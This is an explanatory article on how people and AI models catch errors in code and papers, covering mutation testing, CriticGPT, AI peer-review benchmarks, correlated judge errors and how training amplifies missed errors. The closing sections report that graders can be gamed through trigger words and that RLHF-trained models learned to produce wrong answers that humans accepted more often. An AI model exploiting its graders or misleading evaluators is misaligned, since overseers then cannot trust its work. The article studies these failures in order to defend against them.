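A third test, that the median of 4, 9, 1, 6 and 2 is 4, catches the first two surviving mutants. The last mutant agrees with the original on every list of odd length, so only a list of even length can distinguish them. For 1, 2, 3 and 4, the original returns 3 and the mutant returns 2. A tester who works out the correct median, 2.5, discovers that both are wrong.

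Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them, and someone has to pick them out by hand. Mutants may also be easier to catch than real bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that review hardware designs, found that artificial mutants did not reveal some of the reviewers' misses, and recommends using real defects where possible.

Mutation testing also exposes tests that can't fail. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found such tests in the materials of an earlier study. The tests for one collection of short Python tasks, Mostly Basic Programming Problems, defined their checks but never called them, much like this:

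```python
def check():
    assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

This file runs without error because nothing calls `check()`. Mutation testing would have revealed a problem immediately, since almost every mutant would have survived these tests.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

An AI system that writes a program often writes its tests too. If the system works from the wrong definition of a median, it may include a test that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 3. The faulty function passes, and the test will fail if someone later corrects the function. The same thing can happen when the system misreads the task. If a company wanted completion times only for visitors who finished signing up, but the system included everyone, its tests will probably include everyone too. Mutation testing, which checks whether tests catch deliberate changes to the code, can't reveal this,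 because tests with wrong expected answers can still catch every change.

Asking the same model for tests in a new session may not help much. Nader and colleagues reran models on graph theory problems the models had got wrong, and most of them failed again. Comparing the program with a slow version may also miss an error that both versions contain. Farrag found one case where the reference solution behind a respected set of tests had the same defect as the program under test.

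It is safer for a person to work out a few expected answers from the original request before looking at the code or its tests. These should cover unusual inputs, such as an empty list, a list of even length and a visitor who never finished.

### How many bugs readers miss

Developers who read code carefully still miss many of its problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Reviewers without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Most of the planted problems were flaws such as duplicated code or misleading comments. Only 22% in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs made the code behave wrongly, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how often reviewers miss bugs alone.

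Other reviews in the experiment started from a draft by ChatGPT, which on average pointed out 42% of the planted problems. If the developers had then found half of the remaining problems, matching their rate without a draft, the final reviews should have covered roughly 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The median was 50%, the same as without a draft. The developers mostly stayed near the lines that ChatGPT had commented on, and the extra problems in their reviews were mostly minor. The drafts also saved no time. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automatic review only after they have submitted their own.

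One bug ChatGPT missed was in a function that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but converted them to base 8. A single test with any number above 7 would have caught it.

Reviewers also pay less attention as a long review goes on. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an online experiment in which participants reviewed a change to five files without being told that two of them contained a planted bug. The two faulty files came first and last, in random order, and participants were more likely to find the bug in the one they saw first. When two people review the same change, it makes sense for them to start at opposite ends.

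*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve programmers then judged some of the answers and overlooked 39% of the wrong ones, although all twelve had tried out code from at least one answer. Seven said that thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. The 52% figure is out of date because ChatGPT was then running on GPT-3.5. The 39% figure reflects the readers more than the model, but it comes from only 12 people.

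### OpenAI's critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether a critic, a model that points out possible errors, could help people review code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, as the critic. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and then rate critiques of the altered code. Contractors could easily tell whether a critique had found a bug they had planted. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

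Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code themselves. They could run it and took about 50 minutes per task, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT or the ordinary ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many as CriticGPT did alone. People alone invented the fewest bugs, followed by people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. The paper shows these rates in charts without stating the figures, but calls CriticGPT's rate of invented bugs "still quite high". Critiques that listed more problems included more real bugs and more false ones.

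In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, but it checked only whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that folders with similar names would get through. A file in `/safedir2`, for example, would pass the check. A tester who tried one file inside the folder and one in a completely different place would not have noticed the error.

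OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that trainers preferred critiques written by assisted people to those written by unassisted people more than 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It also reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. The abstract, however, describes the same 63% as a preference over critiques by humans. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong or incomplete, so the figure is hard to use.

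CriticGPT also found errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may have influenced some of the ratings.

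The 2024 tests used short pieces of code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI describes a successor that can search a whole project and run its code, which made it better at finding serious bugs and reduced false alarms. The team deliberately accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. They want a comment to appear only if:

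P(correct) × (cost saved) > (cost of checking) + P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a missed bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 23% chance of being right. If a missed bug would waste only 15 minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. A reviewer that uses such a threshold won't report some bugs it suspects, so a review without comments doesn't mean the code is correct. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on clean reviews a serious risk.

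By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. It commented on 36% of changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Altering the code doesn't prove that the comment was right. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, possibly in part because the same underlying model had written and reviewed the AI code.

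### Model reviewers in 2026

Model reviewers now miss very few bugs in short programs. Farrag gave six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, pairs of correct and buggy programs in Python and Java. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, these rates were 0.8% and 5.9%.

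Suppose 10 out of 100 programs have bugs. With explanations and fixes, the reviewers would flag nearly all of the 10 and about 5 of the 90 correct programs, so roughly a third of the flags would be false alarms. The fixes also need checking. Of those proposed for buggy programs, 93.1% passed the task's tests, but only 85.1% did on the programs with the strictest tests.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on whether the programs are labeled correctly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code, especially when asked to explain and fix it. When Farrag repeated the experiment with the original labels, the models also appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs. But many of the "correct" programs were wrong, and some were counted several times. Even after an audit with the best public tests, the models' objections led to counterexamples for 79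 programs that had passed. Before dismissing a flag as a false alarm, a reviewer should run the program on the input that the model predicts will fail.

False alarms are a bigger problem in hardware design. According to Farrag's summary of *RTLReviewBench*, twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Having the models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict improved the results more than any other change.

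Finding bugs in a whole software project is much harder. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models were then asked to find bugs in the original code. An agent auditing an entire project at once found under 1% of the collected bugs. Splitting each project into small groups of files helped, but the best run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, found only 20.8%.

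Judges confirmed about 85% of a sample of the models' findings as real bugs, and people who checked some of those findings mostly agreed. But the models found different bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the models' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. The median function's missing branch for lists of even length is a bug of the second kind. Repeated runs of one model also tended to find the same bugs, so running it again adds less than asking someone who uses the software.

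Agreement among models can be misleading. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that all agreed there was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some of them were told to argue against it. A single test that ran the code proved that the flaw didn't exist. False reports like this led the maintainers of curl, a networking tool, to end their programme of rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

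### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Code that passes the available tests may still not be good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with maintainers' judgments on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

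The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, so the result doesn't measure only wrong code. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer could usually revise a change after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The tasks were also small, with original human fixes averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR comparison.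 Longer changes leave more room for problems that tests don't cover.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so another valid solution may fail them. When METR's maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected change for only 1 of 27 problems. In this sample, the tests were too lenient much more often than too strict.

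### What formal verification covers and costs

Formal verification can rule out every input that breaks a stated rule. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, applied it to cryptographic code in the programming language Rust, in a project that the Ethereum Foundation funded. They worked in four steps:

1. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean.
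2. People write the specification as a theorem about the translated code.
3. People and AI systems write the proof.
4. Lean's kernel checks it.

A mistake in this kind of code can produce wrong results without any visible failure. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, mainly detects crashes and similar failures, so it could easily miss such a mistake.

The strongest result concerns a short function with 13 arithmetic operations. Klaus and colleagues proved that none of the operations can produce a number too large for the computer to store, and that the function's answer always matches the mathematical definition. The function works with remainders after division by a prime p. The proof holds only when p² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, which means p must be below 2³².

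A correct proof may establish little. An AI system called Aleph proved two theorems about a function that decides how much to shrink a problem in each round of a calculation. The theorems set upper limits on the function's result, so a useless function that always returned zero would satisfy both. As printed, the second theorem covers only rounds with no further input to come, although the paper describes it as a general limit. The paper's summary lists six theorems about this function under "What was proved", but according to the main text, four of them still have gaps.

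The translation leaves some code out. When the tools couldn't handle the production code, Klaus and colleagues wrote a simpler version of its mathematical core and verified that version, so the result also depends on whether it behaves like the original. The method doesn't cover "unsafe" Rust, where programmers bypass some of the language's protections.

The paper doesn't report how many hours or how much money the work took. It says that two earlier landmarks, the verified operating system core seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert, each took many person-years, and that this approach needs far less effort because it covers only critical components. Aleph handled branches and simple arithmetic well, but people still had to choose the specifications and find the loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. Better AI systems will probably do more of the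 proofs, but somebody will still have to decide what the program should do. For a function like the median, comparing its output with that of a slow version takes a few minutes and is usually enough. A proof is worth the extra work for small pieces of code where one rare failure would do serious damage.

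## Using language models to review whole documents

A language model can read a 20-page paper and list possible errors in about two minutes, for less than a dollar. A person might look up one reference in that time. But a model that reviews a whole document, unlike one that grades a single proof or function, also has to choose which statements to check, so it can miss an error because it never checked the statement containing it.

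### Setting up a model reviewer

A request to "review this paper" invites general remarks about quality. To find errors, it's better to divide the job into steps:

1. Give the model the source file if there is one, since faulty text from a PDF causes false alarms.
2. Split a long document into passages. With each passage, include its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, notation and claims so far, so that the model can notice when a symbol changes its meaning.
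3. Ask for specific kinds of error. For each one, the model should quote the passage and explain the problem.
4. Verify every flag. Depending on the error, this means running a calculation, opening the cited source or asking a fresh copy of the model to look for mistakes in the objection.
5. Merge duplicates and put the most serious errors first.
6. Ask for an overall verdict separately, if anyone needs one.

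For the invented sign-up report, a good comment from the model would quote "142 visitors (62%)" and note that 142 out of 200 is 71%, which a reader can confirm in seconds.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested OpenAIReview, a program from a University of Chicago lab that reads passage by passage in this way. With GPT-5.5 it found 71.6% of the errors planted in 24 papers, compared with 59.8% when the same model read each paper all at once. Most of the gain came from catching more false claims and flawed experiments. The two methods were about equally good at finding small changes to equations (47.3% and 45.8%).

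Splitting the document isn't enough by itself to find more errors. Another program in the test, coarse, gives each section to a separate agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 20.7% of the errors, while a single prompt to the same model found 31.0%. Coarse reports only five to ten priority comments per paper, so it probably leaves out errors that its agents detected.

The instructions given to a model matter at least as much as how the document is split. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in mathematics, numbers, citations and general content, such as a result that contradicts the method. Models reviewed the papers with one of three prompts: a single sentence asking for a referee report, a 471-word prompt naming the four kinds of error, or nearly 6,000 words of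 detailed instructions. The table includes Skepthical, a reviewer the same researchers built from several models and tools. False flags are the share of a system's flags on unaltered papers that were clearly wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, astrophysics | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
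| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 471 words | 20.9% | 48.9% | 27.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

Naming the kinds of error helped every model, including Claude Opus 4.7, but also produced more false flags. In astrophysics, the full instructions removed most of these. After allowing for chance, Skepthical found no more errors than GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and $2.41 per paper, while a single call with the full instructions cost 55 cents on average. Its main advantage is that fewer of its flags were false.

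### Making the model use its tools

A model with access to tools may not use them. The same researchers tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could run programs and download papers. When the prompt was one sentence, it only read the paper and found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the full instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to check the astrophysics papers and found 91.1% of the wrong numbers, more than any other system, but it never opened a cited paper.

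Skepthical's program requires it to open the cited papers. In astrophysics, it found 46.7% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 29%. It had no such lead in machine learning. The models seem to have learned enough of that field's literature to detect many false citations without opening the sources, so opening them matters most in subjects the models have learned less about.

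When Skepthical's citation and number checks missed a planted error, it was usually because Skepthical had never selected the statement for checking. One remedy is to have a simple program list every number and citation first, then require a result for each item. Skepthical found 31 mathematical errors in astrophysics, but its algebra tool identified only 7 of them, and the models reading the whole paper found most of the rest.

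### How many errors model reviewers miss

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) set models the harder task of finding an error planted in a paper to undermine one of its main claims. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro planted the errors in papers accepted at the ICML 2025 conference. The model that had written each error then tried to find it, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. This left 713 altered papers. Five models read them as PDFs and could each return up to ten suspicious passages per paper, most important first.

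GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of cases, but its first choice was right only 9.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, listing the error in 19.8% of cases. GPT-5 typically returned nine passages per paper, and nobody checked whether the passages without the planted error contained real errors, so the test does not measure false alarms.

The filter explains part of the high miss rate. Only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 wrote passed it, so the test consists of errors that a strong model had already missed. Litvak's first set of planted errors in the psychology papers was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting necessary information as well as inserting mistakes.

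In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-5 but got a better result. One copy of the model lists possible mistakes, then another tries to remove the false ones. They planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them. It found formula errors most often (66.7%) and cross-reference errors, such as a sentence that points to the wrong table, least often (53.8%).

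The next table gives the best result from each test, and shows which tests also checked the flags.

| Test | Best reviewer | Planted errors missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, up to ten passages | 60.9% | Not measured |
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5, two passes | 40.0% | 16.8% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 29% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, passage by passage | 28.4% | Not measured |
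| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | Skepthical | 29.4% | 2.8% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | GPT-5.5, full instructions | 18.9% | 13.0% |

The 2026 models missed fewer errors than GPT-5 did in 2025, but the tests differ too much to show how much of the gain is due to the models. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may miss fewer still. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of their planted errors and found that two were not errors and five were debatable. A perfect reviewer would not flag some of these, and would therefore appear to have missed errors.

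### How many flags are right

Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand all 316 flags from 60 published papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They found that 263 of the flags (83.2%) were real mistakes. In an ICLR paper from 2020, one faulty step invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Most of the false flags came from badly extracted text or unusual notation. For example, the checker flagged a probability vector called Z, apparently because that letter usually stands for something else.

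The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes. Of those fixes, 157 were correct, so it correctly fixed 65% of the confirmed mistakes. According to the abstract, it proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, but that figure is the share of proposed fixes that were correct.

The much lower figures for false flags in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* deserve less confidence. Models judged most kinds of flag, and no person checked those judgements. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged whether mathematical flags were right, including Skepthical's. Across the leading systems, it rejected 30% of the mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. If the module tends to make the same mistakes as Skepthical, it will accept too many of Skepthical's flags and reject too many from its competitors.

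At the other extreme, a model judged 60% of a sample of 379 findings from *sciwrite-lint* to be false alarms, 14% to be right and 26% to be uncertain. Most of the false alarms came from searching databases for references. These percentages are shares of findings, not of correct items, so they can't replace the false alarm rate in the earlier formulas.

Evidence from real users is limited. People who tried OpenAIReview online liked 407 comments and disliked 283, but they voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw. A model classified 109 of the dislikes as responses to false alarms. Anyone setting up a model reviewer will learn more from checking 50 of its comments on their own documents than from these votes.

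The number of flags matters as well as their accuracy. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, checking one paper's comments would take about an hour and three quarters. The 60 papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked had about five flags each.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues then ran their checker on 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and a machine learning journal. The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when they ran the checker on only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain the whole increase.

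These are counts of flags, not confirmed mistakes. If 83.2% of the flags are right and the checker finds 60% of all mistakes, the true average is the average number of flags per paper times 0.832/0.60, or about 5.3 mistakes per paper in 2021 and 8.2 in 2025. This correction is rough because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It also can't confirm the trend, because the comparison over time assumes that the checker was equally accurate for every year.

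Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker marked at least one as potentially serious in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers, but its severity ratings are unreliable. Human checkers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes serious, and the model had marked only 62 of those as serious. A reader who looked only at flags marked as serious would have missed the other 24.

### Keeping errors apart from the verdict

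In *BadScientist* (October 2025), model reviewers sometimes raised a concern about a paper and still recommended accepting it. A list of errors lets a person decide how much each one matters, whereas an overall score can obscure an objection if the reviewer rated the rest highly.

A model reviewer's scores also depend on how a paper is worded. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite human-authored papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the content. After it rewrote 40% of the text, a model reviewer's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. With an acceptance threshold of 6, a rise of that size would get some rejected papers accepted.

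The same researchers compared 100 human-authored conference submissions with AI-written papers on the same topics. The AI system had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all preferred the AI-written papers on average, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. For the 15 pairs where the models favoured the AI-written paper most, human judges chose the human-authored paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the AI-written one in 10. Thirty judgements are too few to show that people prefer human-authored papers, but these judges didn't share the models' preference.

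Length doesn't explain the higher scores, because the AI-written papers were shorter. Model graders in the earlier tests sometimes rejected long proofs, favoured answers that cited more widely or gave credit for formatting. But only the rewriting experiment kept the content fixed, and it changed the whole style at once, so none of these tests shows how much adding only references or headings would raise the score a model gives.

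Model reviewers may also penalise candour. Li and colleagues paired papers about the risks or failures of AI models with papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. All three reviewing models scored the papers about risks or failures lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. A company that ranks internal reports by a model's score could reward those that leave out bad news.

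A paper can score higher after revision and still contain errors. When a model acted as the author and revised papers in response to model reviews, the scores usually rose. But people who compared the versions found that the revisions had dealt with only 81 of 174 issues that a change to the text could have fixed.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than it seems

Suppose a document collection contains 200 errors and each of two reviewers misses 30% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 30% of the 60 errors the first missed, leaving 18, or 9% of the total. But if the errors the first reviewer missed are also hard for the second, who misses 70% of them, 42 remain, or 21% of the total.

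The difference depends on the correlation between the reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each reviewer misses a share m and the correlation is ρ, together they miss:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two models each miss 30% of errors (m = 0.3) and both miss the same 21%, the correlation between their misses is 0.57. Leading models' errors can be about that correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

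A related formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three models above, this gives 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and people often disagreed about the answer, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible.

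Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues made a panel more varied by adding five weaker models to six leading ones, which made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. They report in their introduction that the mixed panel was also the most accurate, but their results support this for only one of two datasets. On the other, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

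Taking a majority vote among models can outvote a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

When several models review a document, it makes sense to pool their flags and verify each one, rather than keep only those that a majority raised, because one correct flag is enough to reveal an error. If only one of 15 models flags a wrong percentage, anyone can still confirm the error by recalculating it.

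Pooling several models' findings still misses far more errors than it would if the models' misses were independent. Nguyen and colleagues ran six models passage by passage, and each missed between 28.4% and 67.0% of the planted errors. If those misses had been independent, the share missed by all six would have been only 0.7%. The actual share was 16.7%, although some of the planted "errors" that all six missed may not be errors at all.

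Pooling runs also produces more comments. The eleven runs in Litvak's published ranking made 3,641 comments on ten papers. Together they found 22 more errors than the best run alone, but made seven times as many comments, counting duplicates. Running the same model three times found nothing new.

Giving reviewers different ways of working seems to help most. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Skepthical missed 29% of the errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code with full instructions missed 39%. The correlation between their misses was only 0.27, so together they would miss about 17%. For citations and numbers the correlation was about 0.04, probably because Skepthical opened the cited papers while Claude Code wrote scripts.

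### Dividing the work between tools, models and people

An ordinary program should first check anything that a fixed rule can decide. The rule-based checks in *sciwrite-lint* found 67 of 68 planted citations and cross-references that led nowhere, with no false alarms. Programs can also recalculate totals, percentages and p-values. They can't detect that a sentence refers to the wrong table if that table exists, so a model or a person still has to check the meaning.

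Models are most useful for checking a whole document for consistency. They can compare the abstract with the results, follow a symbol through 20 pages and check every derivation. If there is money for two reviews, the second should use another model with different tools, possibly a specialised service. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewer that costs about $50 per paper, found 57 of Litvak's 100 errors but contributed more unique finds than any other system. GPT-5.5 cost 30 cents per paper, so the extra expense makes sense only where an error would have serious consequences.

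People need to verify the flags that a program can't check, such as those on difficult citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations with planted errors. The models nearly always noticed a citation to the wrong case. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5–60.6% of the errors in court opinions, often because they accepted any passage on the same topic. A lawyer can avoid that mistake by reading the passage.

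People also notice different things from AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 conference papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. The AI systems wrote most of the comments on claims, experiments and mathematics. The reviews raised about 31 passages or concerns per paper, and only seven of these came up in both human and AI reviews.

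As with code, a human reviewer should make their own notes before opening the model's list. They can spend that time looking for omissions, which model reviewers are especially prone to miss. In one of Litvak's papers, the deleted text included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. If a reviewer had made a short list of what any complete report must contain before starting to read, they would think to ask for that statement.

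## What training does with the errors graders miss

A missed error in a finished report harms whoever relies on the report. A missed error during training also changes the model, because training makes the outputs that graders rate highly more likely.

### From verdict to reward

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
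2. A grader scores each one, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Three are correct, two contain an error that the grader misses, and three contain an error that it catches. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.625. Each of the five passing answers scores 0.375 above that, so training favours the two wrong ones as strongly as the three correct ones. If the question is so hard that none of the eight answers is correct, training favours only the answers with missed errors.

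### One round of selection

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are correct, 30% are wrong but plausible, and 30% are visibly wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one round of training multiplies each share by the grader's pass rate for that kind of output, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Kind of output | Share before | Pass rate | Product | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 95% | 38% | 66% |
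| Wrong but plausible | 30% | 60% | 18% | 31% |
| Visibly wrong | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 66%, so the training has worked. But the remaining errors are harder to catch. Before training, the grader passed 19.5 of every 60 wrong outputs, a miss rate of 32.5%. Afterwards nearly all the wrong outputs are plausible ones, and the same grader's miss rate is:

(0.313 × 0.6 + 0.026 × 0.05) / 0.339 = 56%

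Anyone relying on the old miss rate would expect 15% of the passed outputs to be wrong, but the true share is 23%.

In this example accuracy keeps rising, to 77% after a second round, because correct outputs pass more often than any other kind. Accuracy eventually falls if some wrong outputs pass even more often than correct ones. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong in a way that always passes. The ratio of these outputs to correct ones starts at 1 to 40 and grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each round, so they outnumber correct outputs after 72 rounds.

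### Random errors and exploitable ones

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of grading error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. With miss rate m and false alarm rate f, a correct answer earns on average 1 − m − f more than a wrong one, so training still favors correct answers as long as this difference is positive. In one study, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards.

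Grader errors do much more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a grader wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. The training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human judgements.

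In one of the study's two tasks, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs for problems that had an average of 34 tests each.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, which are trained to predict human judgements. One was trained on people's evaluations of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human checkers, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average in a pilot study.

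The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

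| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The abstract says acceptance of wrong outputs rose by "24.1%" for reading and "18.3%" for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs on both tasks. On the reading task, someone who guessed would accept half of the wrong answers, and evaluators did worse than that after the models were trained. The models' accuracy barely changed.

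Before training, the wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The wrong programs written after training also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The one written before training passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

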